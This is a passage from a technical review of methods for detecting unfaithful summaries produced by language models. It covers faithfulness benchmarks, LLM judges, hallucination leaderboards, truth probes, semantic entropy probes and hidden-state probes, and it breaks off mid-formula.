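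Tamber and colleagues compared such checkers using balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of faulty summaries that a checker flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes. Guessing gives 50% whatever the base rate. In the results below, each checker read the whole summary at once, and the two judges used a prompt from FACTS Grounding, another benchmark of faithfulness:

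| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million parameters) | 76.6% | 64.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck (355 million) | 74.2% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 81.6% | 82.6% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.1% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

Vectara's own detector, HHEM, has an unfairly low score on FaithBench because the articles were chosen using disagreements among a group of detectors that included it. But MiniCheck wasn't used to choose the articles, and it also did little better than guessing on FaithBench. On the RAGTruth summaries, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck came close to GPT-4o, so a small checker can compete on ordinary articles.

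Splitting summaries into claims raised HHEM's score on FaithBench from 52.6% to 66.7%, but lowered the larger MiniCheck's score on the RAGTruth summaries from 79.4% to 73.3%. No method in the comparison reached an average of 78% across the four datasets.

### Giving the judge human labels

Tamber and colleagues improved on these results with FaithJudge, which shows the judge how people labelled other summaries of the same article. To test it on FaithBench, they had the judge classify a summary after seeing the article's nine other summaries, along with their unsupported spans, the matching parts of the source and the annotators' labels.

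Suppose another model's summary of the Eastmere article had blamed a storm for the repairs, and annotators had marked "after a storm" as unsupported. A judge given this label has a strong hint that the article gives no cause for the repairs, and should be more likely to mark the claim about the lorry as unsupported too.

The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy on FaithBench, first with the best of three ordinary prompts and then with FaithJudge:

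| Judge | Best ordinary prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |

The best judge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. FaithJudge's gain over an ordinary prompt is smaller on easier material. On summaries from RAGTruth, o3-mini scored 84.9% with FaithJudge and 80.3% without it.

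Even with FaithJudge, o3-mini had difficulty detecting true additions, flagging only 34 of the 84 benign summaries. When Tamber and colleagues counted benign and questionable content as errors, its balanced accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 65.2% with the ordinary prompt. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the labels, since the annotators often disagreed about these two categories and the researchers found some mistakes in the annotations.

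FaithJudge can't check a summary of a new document, because it needs labelled summaries of that document first. It is useful for ranking models on a fixed set of articles. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, the FaithJudge ranking ordered six differently from the human labels. Vectara's existing leaderboard, which relied on HHEM, ordered 16 differently.

### How common the errors are now

The widest survey of recent models is the leaderboard run by Vectara, a vendor. Each model is told to summarise articles using only the information given, without inferring anything. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of a model's summaries that count as hallucinations, excluding articles it declined to summarise.

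In late 2025, Vectara replaced its set of about 1,000 articles. Half of those were shorter than roughly 217 words, and the leading models had similarly low hallucination rates on them. The new set has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are technically complex. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate on the new set, 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%.

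These rates are much higher than the old ones because the new articles are harder to summarise. When Vectara reran existing models on them, those models' rates rose too. On the new set, rates were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally increased with article length. The ranking is a less clear comparison of models than it appears, since a longer summary contains more claims that could be wrong.

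HHEM's mistakes affect the rates too. If p is the true share of faulty summaries, r the share of those that a detector flags, and f the share of sound summaries that it flags by mistake, the measured rate is

m = p·r + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose that 5% of a model's summaries are faulty, and that a detector catches 70% of them but also flags 8% of the sound ones. The measured rate is then 3.5% + 7.6%, or about 11%, and about two-thirds of the flagged summaries are sound. The leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM that may well be better than the open one in the table above, but a small difference between two models could still come from HHEM misjudging one model's style more often than the other's.

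The estimated error rate can change considerably with the choice of detector. Tamber and colleagues ran FaithJudge with three different judge models on the same 511 responses by o3-mini, which included summaries, answers and descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash found errors in 29 responses (6%), o3-mini itself in 64 (13%) and Llama 4 Maverick in 94 (18%).

The choice of articles changes the error rate by a similar amount. With o3-mini as judge, GPT-4o made errors in 15 of 150 summaries of RAGTruth articles (10%) and 29 of 72 summaries of FaithBench articles (40%). Even the RAGTruth figure may be too high for ordinary news, because the researchers had excluded articles that every earlier model summarised without error.

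Error rates also depend on whether sentences or whole summaries are counted. Ding and colleagues found errors in 6% of GPT-5's summary sentences. If errors fell independently, about 27% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one. This does not contradict Vectara's figure for GPT-5, because the articles and the definition of an error also differ. Unfaithful summaries still seem to have been common in the leading models of 2025, ranging from a few in a hundred to several in ten, depending on the material.

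### What judges miss in long sources

A summary of a novel is harder to check, because the evidence for a single sentence may lie in chapters far apart. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark that uses 29 Chinese novels and chapters from English ones, tests detectors on sources of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Its test set has 600 summaries, half of them faulty. Some of the errors are organic, and other language models supplied their first labels. The rest are synthetic, made by rewriting human summaries to include eight types of error. Two researchers checked 204 of the test summaries against the sources.

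Strong judges were good at noticing wrong numbers and altered events. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the numerical errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 79% of the altered events. But GPT-5.2 identified only 36% of the temporal errors, in which the summary gets the order of events wrong. False causes were also among the hardest errors to find. A judge earned credit only if its explanation named the right error, so it could flag a faulty summary and still miss one of the mistakes in it.

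Temporal errors are hard to detect partly because each event does occur in the source. If a character in a novel sells her house and then leaves her husband, a summary that reverses the order still contains two supported claims, so checking each claim separately would miss the error. Unclear labels are unlikely to explain the low recall, since the two researchers' chance-corrected agreement on temporal errors was 0.82, the lowest for any type but still high.

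A judge can also miss a wrong number if that number appears elsewhere in the source. In one novel, an emperor leads 40,000 men against a rebellion, while another army of 70,000 has gone to what is now Vietnam. A summary said he sent 70,000 men against the rebels, and DeepSeek-V4 gave the summary the highest possible score for consistency.

Some judges were less accurate on longer sources. Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy fell from 76% at 16,000 tokens to 67% at 100,000, and GPT-5.2's fell from 79% to 74%, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 79% to 83%. Only 100 summaries were tested at the longest source length, so differences of a few points mean little. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had done well on news, but it flagged only 2% of the faulty summaries even at 16,000 tokens.

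One remedy is to cut the summary into short segments and check each against the most relevant part of the novel. The benchmark's developers tried this at 64,000 tokens, rejecting a summary if any segment failed. GPT-5.2 caught 86% of the faulty summaries, up from 80%, and passed about as many sound ones as before. DeepSeek-V3 also caught 86%, up from 38%, but it passed only 16% of the sound summaries, down from 98%. Its occasional false alarms had added up over many segments, as in the calculation with twenty claims.

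Training on the benchmark helped much more, but mainly when the training data included synthetic errors. At 16,000 tokens, the open model Qwen3-8B had a balanced accuracy of 57% before training. Training only on summaries that models had written themselves raised it to 58%, while training on the full set, which included synthetic errors, raised it to 77%. The developers conclude that the synthetic errors are valuable training material. But the test set contains errors made by the same method, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the style of rewritten summaries.

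## Do detectors built for closed-book errors carry over?

Much of the optimism about internal-state detectors comes from closed-book experiments. Some tested whether a model's hidden states differ between true and false statements, and others measured the model's uncertainty between several answers. Neither property involves a source text, so good results on questions answered from memory may not extend to summaries.

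### A probe for true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model's internal state can reveal whether a statement the model reads or writes is true. Their detector, SAPLMA, is a small neural network with three hidden layers. It takes the hidden state of the statement's last token from one layer of the LLM and outputs the probability that the statement is true.

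The training statements covered cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. ChatGPT generated the statements about scientific facts. For the other five topics, Azaria and Mitchell filled in sentence templates from tables of facts. They made the false versions by inserting a random wrong value, so that "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" became "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". They trained SAPLMA on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

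*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same results. At layer 16 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, SAPLMA classified 83% of the statements correctly on average, ranging from about 70% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. Asking a language model directly whether each statement was true gave only 56% accuracy. Azaria and Mitchell found that the probability a model assigns to a sentence is also a less reliable guide to its truth than SAPLMA, because it depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are.

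SAPLMA also had some success on model-written text. Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7B, an older open model, true statements and had it write the sentence after each one. Human judges checked the results, which left 245 usable statements. SAPLMA's AUROC on these was about 0.76.

But many of the false training statements are absurd. One says that the zebra "uses flying for locomotion", which a modern model would be unlikely to write. Servedio and colleagues therefore built a harder test using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. They chose false statements whose perplexity was at most 10% above that of the true version. At layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, SAPLMA's accuracy fell from 83% to 74%, or to 77% when they retrained it on similar statements, so it was still detecting more than implausible wording.

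SAPLMA did much worse on the model's own answers to trivia questions. Servedio and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B each question ten times and kept the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. They trained and tested it on those answers. Average accuracy was between about 56% and 59%, depending on the model and layer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

This is a demanding test because each question has roughly as many right answers as wrong ones, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising which questions are hard for the model. Probes can use that shortcut on ordinary question-answering tests, which may explain some of the success of truth probes elsewhere.

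Levinstein and Herrmann raised a more basic objection, which Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. If a probe detects truth, adding "not" to a statement should reverse the probe's output. "Hydrogen does not have an atomic number of 1" is false, so it should get a low score. But SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when the test sentences were negated versions of the originals.

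The probe may have learned a property such as "true and contains no negation". In a set of simple affirmative statements, that property coincides with truth, so a high test score does not show which of the two the probe learned. Hidden states may still contain information about truth, but a probe can score well without detecting it, and a probe for faithfulness could fail in the same way.

### Measuring indecision

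Semantic entropy, a method by Farquhar and colleagues, measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. According to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), the reasoning is that a model should answer consistently if it knows the answer, but may give a different answer each time if it doesn't.

The method starts by sampling N answers with some randomness. An entailment model then compares them, and two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. If group k contains n_k answers, its share is p_k = n_k/N. The semantic entropy is

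H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where the sum runs over all the groups.

For example, a model might give these five answers when asked when the Golden Gate Bridge opened: "1937", "It opened in 1937", "The bridge opened in 1937", "1927" and "1933". The first three mean the same thing, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95.

If all five answers agreed, H would be 0, and if all five differed, it would be ln 5, or about 1.61. The calculation doesn't use the correct year, so a model that answered "1927" every time would get an entropy of 0, the same as a model that was always right.

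Sampling five to ten answers for each check takes five to ten times as much computation as answering once. Kossen and colleagues reduced this computation with semantic entropy probes, linear probes that predict from one hidden state whether the entropy would be high or low. To train the probes, they had a model answer each question once and stored a hidden state, then sampled ten more answers and computed the entropy. They split the entropies into a high group and a low group at the threshold that kept the values within each group as close together as possible. These groups served as the training labels, so nobody had to check whether the answers were correct.

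The probes predicted high entropy with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95 across several models and four question-answering datasets. They worked even when they read only the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun its answer. Some of the highest scores came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no questions have few possible answers, so their entropy tends to be low, and a probe could do well on that dataset by recognising the type of question.

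Kossen and colleagues also tested how well the probes found wrong answers. On familiar tasks, semantic entropy probes did about as well as probes trained on whether answers were correct. On new tasks, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher on average, depending on the model and answer length. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe.

The researchers suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on facts outside the model. Faithfulness depends on a source that is outside the model's parameters but in its input, so it fits neither description neatly.

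Kossen and colleagues usually gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions alone, but in one experiment they added a passage that made the answer easy to find. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it was trained without passages. This is good evidence that the probe tracks the model's uncertainty.

This result is less encouraging for finding open-book errors. With the passage, the model became much more consistent overall, but 22% of its answers were still wrong. The averages don't show whether those wrong answers had high entropy. If the model gave some of them consistently, a detector based on entropy would miss them.

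### Longer texts and unfamiliar tasks

Even the longer answers in Kossen and colleagues' experiments were single sentences of about 100 characters. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) extended probing to longer texts, using open models with up to 405 billion parameters. It found that hidden states strongly predicted whether the text was factual. A probe that used a single response did about as well as methods that sample many responses, with up to 100 times less computation. The probes also worked on text written by other models, using the hidden states of smaller open models that processed the text.

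These results make it less likely that probing works only for short answers. But the probes predict factuality rather than faithfulness, and summaries differ from trivia answers in more than length.

A probe can fail even when the kind of question changes. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tested linear probes on Gemma 3 12B with three datasets: trivia questions, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Probes trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.57. Adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input raised the AUROC on trivia from 0.55 to 0.63 but did not help consistently on the other datasets.

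They attribute the poor transfer to differences in answer format and type of error. Semantic entropy probes may do somewhat better. Kossen and colleagues found that these probes transferred better than correctness probes, but they tested this on four datasets of factual questions. Summaries differ from all of these tasks in format and in what counts as an error.

### What the signals would show in a summary

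Stored knowledge and indecision could each be useful for some errors in a summary. Take the Eastmere article's misprinted £3.2 million again, and suppose that the summariser learned in training both the true cost, £2.3 million, and the year the bridge opened, 1931. The table gives the signals one would expect for four possible statements:

| Statement in the summary | Faithful? | Compared with stored knowledge | Indecision across samples |
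|---|---|---|---|
| "A lorry damaged the bridge last year." | No | The model has no relevant fact | High if other samples blame a storm or rust |
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | No | Agrees, so no warning | Low if the model is sure of the year |
| "The work will start in April." | No | The model has no relevant fact | Low if the model misreads the article the same way each time |
| "The repairs will cost £3.2 million." | Yes | Conflicts, so a false alarm is possible | High if some samples give £2.3 million |

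Of the three errors, semantic entropy is most likely to detect the lorry, because a model that invents a cause is unlikely to invent the same one each time. It would probably miss the opening year, and it would miss the wrong month if the model consistently misread the article. A truth probe might not detect any of them, since none contradicts something the model has learned.

Semantic entropy can also be high when whole summaries are faithful but include different details. One might mention the ferry while another mentions the cost. Neither entails the other, so they would go into different groups. Five faithful summaries could therefore get the maximum entropy of 1.61. Comparing individual claims would avoid this, and researchers have done so for paragraphs written from memory, but it requires extra steps to extract and test each claim.

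There is some direct evidence that truth probes do poorly on summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues report an AUROC of only about 0.60 for SAPLMA on RAGTruth summaries by Llama-2-7B.

### The same model with and without a source

Simhi and colleagues compared open-book and closed-book errors in the same models. They tested the models on short-answer questions, so their results are evidence about the effect of giving a model a source, but not about summarisation specifically.

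In both settings, the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer from memory, meaning it gave the remembered answer in at least four of five samples. The errors were therefore unlikely to be caused by ignorance.

For the closed-book dataset, Simhi and colleagues placed three example questions before each trivia question, with either correct answers or wrong ones, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. Wrong examples can lead a model to answer wrongly even when it could otherwise answer correctly. They then checked where the right answer ranked among the model's possible next tokens. If the wrong examples lowered its rank, and the model had answered correctly after the correct examples, they labelled the case a hallucination. If the rank stayed the same, they labelled it grounded.

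The open-book dataset consists of altered passages like the one about chromosomes. In it, a case counts as grounded if the model ranked the passage's answer above the remembered one, and as a hallucination if it ranked the remembered answer higher.

Hallucinated answers are therefore usually true in the open-book dataset, whereas they are false in the closed-book one. A perfect detector of false answers would find the closed-book hallucinations, but on the open-book dataset it would flag the grounded answers and miss the hallucinated ones.

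Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Llama-2-7B's internal states just before it answered. At most layers, the classifiers did significantly better than chance in both the closed-book and open-book settings. Adding the answer to the open-book input raised accuracy above 90% at most layers. That figure may overstate how well the classifiers detect hallucinations, because a classifier could learn to recognise odd answers without comparing them with the passage. Some of the altered answers are strange. For example, one passage says that a cartoon "was released in Tomorrow".

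Classifiers trained in the closed-book setting did poorly in the open-book setting, and vice versa. By contrast, a classifier trained on Goat-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, beat chance on Llama-2-7B in the same setting, though it did much worse than one trained on Llama-2-7B itself. The datasets also differed in their questions, prompt formats and labelling rules, so the failure to transfer between settings can't be attributed entirely to the source. But the failure means that success in detecting closed-book errors is weak evidence of success with open-book ones, even in the same model.

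The researchers also tried to prevent the errors by changing the model's internal activations as it generated an answer. They computed the average activation before grounded answers and subtracted the average before hallucinated ones. They then added a multiple of this difference, d, to the model's activation, v:

v_new = v + αd.

The number α sets the strength of the change. In the results below, α was 5, and the researchers made the change only in places where a classifier predicted a hallucination. The table gives the share of cases in which Llama-2-7B generated the desired answer:

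| Where they made the change | Open-book | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8% | 49% |
| Attention output | 20% | 56% |
| Individual attention heads | 21% | 50% |
| Feed-forward output | 10% | 49% |
| Hidden state as a whole | 14% | 62% |

Changing attention worked best in the open-book setting, while changing the whole hidden state worked best in the closed-book one. This fits the fact that information from a passage can reach the answer only through attention. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers one dataset in each setting. In the open-book setting, changing the whole hidden state also made the model worse at predicting text in general, raising its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8 to 59. In the closed-book setting, perplexity hardly changed.

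### Training on correctness or on support

A probe trained for closed-book errors might fail on source-based ones because of its training labels, even if the hidden states contain the right information. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared probes trained on two kinds of label. Each was a logistic regression on the hidden states of a separate model that read the finished response, and all were tested on the same 2,700 RAGTruth responses.

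One set of probes was trained on question-answering examples with no source, 428,619 for three of the reading models and 100,000 for the fourth. Each answer was labelled correct or incorrect based on how many words it shared with a reference answer. The other probes were trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses with their sources. Each response was labelled according to whether human annotators had found any unsupported content in it.

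In the usual version of the source-trained probes, Rathmayr and colleagues compressed each hidden state to 512 numbers, which made it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. The table also includes a version without compression, because the probes trained on correctness didn't use it:

| Model whose states the probe reads | Correctness labels, no source | Source-based labels, uncompressed | Source-based labels, compressed |
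|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.642 | 0.851 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.723 | 0.810 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.662 | 0.801 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.888 |

The compressed probes led by 0.16 to 0.24 AUROC. The uncompressed probes, which are a closer comparison, led by 0.08 to 0.21. Having at least six times as many training examples did not make up for the mismatch in labels.

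Other differences may explain part of this gap. The probes trained on correctness read a different layer, and the models they read ran at lower numerical precision. The source-trained probes also had the advantage of training on data with the same tasks and annotation rules as the test data, and a probe can raise its combined score on RAGTruth's three tasks just by recognising the task.

The probes trained on correctness beat chance, but this is weak evidence that they detected unsupported content, because ranking the same responses by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664, higher than two of the four probes. These scores pool the three tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries. Still, they are a practical reason to train a summary detector on examples that people have checked against a source, even if far more examples of right and wrong answers are available.

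## Can a probe find errors in the hidden states of the model that wrote the summary?

CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama-2-13B write summaries of news articles, asked annotators to mark the unsupported words, and trained probes to find those words from the model's hidden states. The probes did better than the text-based checkers of the time and a professional annotator. But their performance depended heavily on the kind of data they were trained on, and later experiments on other summaries gave weaker results.

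### Writing and marking the summaries

The articles came from CNN/DailyMail. The researchers put "TL;DR:" after each article, a string that often introduces a summary on the internet, and kept the first three sentences the model then wrote. The model sampled each token from its two most probable candidates, in proportion to their probabilities. The researchers chose this setting to get a reasonable number of errors, but it may also have made the errors easier to detect than a normal summariser's. Some probably began where the model sampled the less probable candidate, which would be visible in its probabilities.

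Three annotators marked unsupported tokens in each of the 4,684 summaries, and a token counted as an error if at least two of them marked it. By this rule, 28% of the summaries contained an error. In one article, forecasters first predicted 13 to 20 named storms with seven to 11 hurricanes, then revised this to 13 to 19 storms with six to nine hurricanes. The summary mixed the two forecasts and gave "six to 11 hurricanes".

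The annotators often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (A − C)/(1 − C),

where A is the share of pairs of judgements that agree and C is the share that would agree by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For whole summaries, κ was 0.39. If each annotator flagged about 28% of the summaries, two of them would agree on 60% by chance, and a κ of 0.39 means that they actually agreed on about 75%.

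The researchers also collected 924 dialogue replies, each based on one sentence of background knowledge, and 4,998 restaurant descriptions, each based on a list of attributes. Agreement was higher on these tasks, with κ at 0.50 for the replies and 0.55 for the descriptions.

### Three kinds of probe

Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, and CH-Wang and colleagues trained a separate probe on the hidden states after each of the two steps in every layer, 80 in total. The simplest kind was the linear probe, p = σ(w·h + b), which scores each token using only that token's hidden state.

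The attention-pooling probe also uses the states of earlier tokens in the summary. It first gives each token j so far a weight,

α_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k),

where q is a learned list of numbers and the sum runs over all the summary's tokens so far. It then takes the weighted average of the states and applies a linear classifier to it:

h̄ = Σ_j α_j h_j, p = σ(w·h̄).

Suppose a summary ends with "a lorry damaged", q·h is 2 for "lorry" and 0 for the other two words, and earlier words have negligible weight. The exponentials are then 1, 7.4 and 1, so "lorry" gets 79% of the weight. The probe can therefore keep flagging the clause as suspect after the word that introduced the error.

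The third kind, the ensemble, combines the outputs of all 80 probes:

p = σ(Σ β_i p_i),

where p_i is the output of probe i and β_i is a learned weight. To judge whole summaries, the researchers trained attention-pooling probes on all the tokens at once, with a label for whether the summary contained any marked span.

They used 70% of the data for training, 10% for choices such as which layer to use, and 20% for testing. The summarisation test set therefore had about 940 summaries, of which about 260 were faulty.

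### Scores on whole summaries

The table gives F1 for detecting responses with at least one error:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of pooling probes | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Best single pooling probe | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| SummaC (best text-based checker) | 0.68 | – | – |
| Average log-probability | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
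| Expert human | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Tuned coin | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The tuned coin flags responses at random, at the rate that gives the best F1. The average log-probability is the mean of log P over a response's tokens, so it measures how much probability the model assigned to its own wording. It did surprisingly well on summaries, which suggests that many of the errors occurred where the model's predictions were uncertain.

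Summaries had the lowest scores of the three tasks, but they also had the lowest base rate, which by itself reduces F1. The ensemble beat the coin by 0.32 on summaries, 0.15 on dialogue and 0.19 on descriptions, but the coin also left more room for improvement on summaries. The ensemble closed 56% of the gap between the coin and a perfect score on summaries, compared with 71% on dialogue and 66% on descriptions. Summaries were probably still the hardest task, though by a smaller margin than in the raw scores.

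An F1 of 0.75 would not be enough for a summariser that rarely makes mistakes. If only 6% of its summaries contained an error, as with GPT-3.5 in RAGTruth, most of the summaries the probe flagged could be free of errors.

The comparison with text-based checkers also gives the probes an advantage. The probes were trained on about 3,300 summaries by the same model, labelled by the same annotators. The checkers had at most a threshold adjusted to this data, and the ChatGPT judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is much weaker than current judges. The fairest comparison would be with a text classifier trained on the same summaries and their sources, but none was included. The results therefore show that the hidden states contain useful information, but not that they contain more than a checker could learn from the text.

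### Finding the words that are wrong

CH-Wang and colleagues also tested whether the probes could locate errors within a summary. Annotators often disagreed about where an error began and ended, so the researchers gave the probes partial credit for overlapping spans. Recall is the average share of each annotated span that the probe covers, and precision is the average share of each predicted span that the annotators marked.

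In the Eastmere summary, for example, the annotated span would be the seven words "after a lorry damaged it last year". If a probe flagged "a lorry damaged it" and wrongly flagged "March", its recall would be 4/7, or 0.57. Its precision would be the average of 1 and 0, or 0.50, and its F1 would be 0.53.

On the real summaries, the ensemble of pooling probes scored 0.55, compared with 0.40 for the expert and 0.31 for the coin. The best single linear probe scored 0.52, so a very simple classifier could use the information. The ensemble could help someone decide which parts of a summary to check, but its score is too low to justify deleting flagged words automatically.

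### What beating a human means

The expert, a professional annotator who hadn't helped produce the labels, could study the labelled training data and practised on examples with feedback from the researchers. The annotators' disagreement explains why the expert scored only 0.55 on whole summaries despite this preparation.

Suppose that two annotators each flag a share p of the summaries and that their chance-corrected agreement is κ. If one treats the first annotator's labels as correct, the second annotator's F1 is

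F1 = p + κ(1 − p).

With p = 0.28 and κ = 0.39, this gives 0.56, almost exactly the expert's score. The same calculation gives 0.85 for dialogue and 0.79 for descriptions, where the expert scored 0.89 and 0.79. These figures are approximate because they assume that each annotator flagged about as many responses as are flagged in the final labels. They still suggest that the expert was about as good as the people who produced the labels.

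The probe's advantage is therefore that it predicts the majority vote of three people better than a fourth person does. A probe trained on thousands of such votes can learn what these annotators usually count as an error, and fatigue doesn't affect it on long articles. An error that the expert noticed but two of the three annotators missed counted as a false alarm.

To find out whether the probe is better at detecting unfaithful content, someone would have to recheck the cases where it disagrees with the expert. The labels might be wrong in many of those cases.

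### Layers, types of error and other readers

The probes reached 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4, and on most tasks performance peaked between layers 10 and 20. On summaries it declined after that but rose again over the last ten layers, to its highest point at layer 40. States taken after the feed-forward step worked slightly better than those taken after attention. Combining many layers gave no statistically significant improvement over the best single layer, so there is little evidence that probes on different layers detect different errors.

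A signal that is already strong at layer 4 could come from something fairly simple, such as an unusual name or an improbable number, because the model has had few steps by then to compare the summary with the article. But attention operates from the first layer, so the signal's early appearance doesn't rule out such a comparison.

Extrinsic errors were easier to detect than intrinsic ones at every layer. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that an extrinsic error usually means that the model failed to find the relevant information in the source, while an intrinsic one may mean that it misunderstood the source. By this reasoning, the invented lorry should be easier to detect in the hidden states than the repair date changed from March to April. The evidence is limited, because the layer-by-layer comparison for summaries used errors written by people. Extrinsic errors were also 1.8 times as common,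 which can raise their F1 even if the probe is no better at recognising them.

The researchers then fed the same responses through Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B and trained probes on those models' states. Neither model gave significantly different results from Llama-2-13B. This suggests that the probes don't rely on information found only in the states of the model that wrote the response, although the paper answers the question in its title with "Yes, they do". Another model that reads the source and summary computes states that are just as informative, which is the idea behind observer models.

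### Training on errors that people wrote

CH-Wang and colleagues also tested whether probes could learn from synthetic errors. For summaries, they used BUMP, an existing collection of published CNN/DailyMail summaries that people had edited to make them unfaithful. For the other two tasks, they changed the source instead of the response. In one dialogue example, they changed the source's description of Elvis Presley from one of the most significant cultural icons of the 20th century to one of the "least well-known musicians", which made a reply about his fame unfaithful.

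Half of the examples in each synthetic set contained an error. The table gives F1 for the ensemble:

| Trained on | Tested on | Summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | Organic | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic | Organic | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Organic | Synthetic | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The probe trained on organic summaries almost completely failed on synthetic ones. Flagging every synthetic summary would give an F1 of 0.67, so the probe's 0.17 means that it flagged very few. If at least half of its flags were correct, it caught only about a tenth of the faulty summaries. F1 doesn't show whether the probe still ranked faulty summaries above sound ones. If it did, a lower threshold might have caught more of them.

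The researchers suggest that the annotation rules for the two sets of summaries may have differed. Another possible reason is that every text in BUMP, including the faithful summaries, is human-written apart from its source labels. A probe trained to recognise where Llama makes errors may find few such places in a journalist's sentence with one detail changed.

A probe trained on synthetic errors scored 0.66 on organic errors in summaries, well above random guessing but slightly below SummaC, which needs no access to hidden states. BUMP has only 1,778 summaries, so the smaller training set may explain part of the drop in score. On restaurant descriptions, where the two training sets were the same size, the probe trained on synthetic errors did no better than random guessing. A score of 0.86 or 0.99 on synthetic errors is therefore a poor predictor of how well a probe will detect a model's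 own mistakes.

### Training on another task

If hidden states contained a general sign of unfaithfulness, a probe trained on dialogue should also work on summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues tested this with equal amounts of training data for every probe, which lowered some of the scores:

| Trained on | Tested on summaries | Tested on dialogue | Tested on restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
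| Summaries | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Dialogue | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| The other two tasks together | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Tuned coin, for comparison | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The paper concludes that the probes generalise poorly. This is clearly true for restaurant descriptions, where no probe trained on another task did better than a coin flip. The probe trained on summaries scored 0.06, so it must have flagged hardly any descriptions.

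The results for summaries are more encouraging. Probes that had never seen a labelled summary scored between 0.65 and 0.68, close to the 0.70 of the probe trained on summaries. All of these probes may have learned to detect low confidence, since the average log-probability alone scored 0.64. But this can't easily explain the failure on BUMP. Models usually assign lower probability to human-written text than to their own output, so a probe that detected only low confidence should have flagged many of the summaries in BUMP.

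CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether a larger mixture of tasks would produce a general detector or whether no consistent signal exists.

### Comparing the summary's states with the source's

The probes above read only the states of the summary's tokens, although the source influences those states through attention. *Attention Head Embeddings with Trainable Deep Kernels for Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (Oblovatny, Bazarova and Zaytsev, 2025) explicitly compares the states of the prompt, which contains the source, with those of the response. It treats a given attention head's output for each token as a point in space, so the prompt forms one cloud of points and the response forms another.

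They measure the distance between the clouds with maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistic for comparing two distributions. In one of the versions they tried, it amounts to

D = 2·d(P, R) − d(P, P) − d(R, R),

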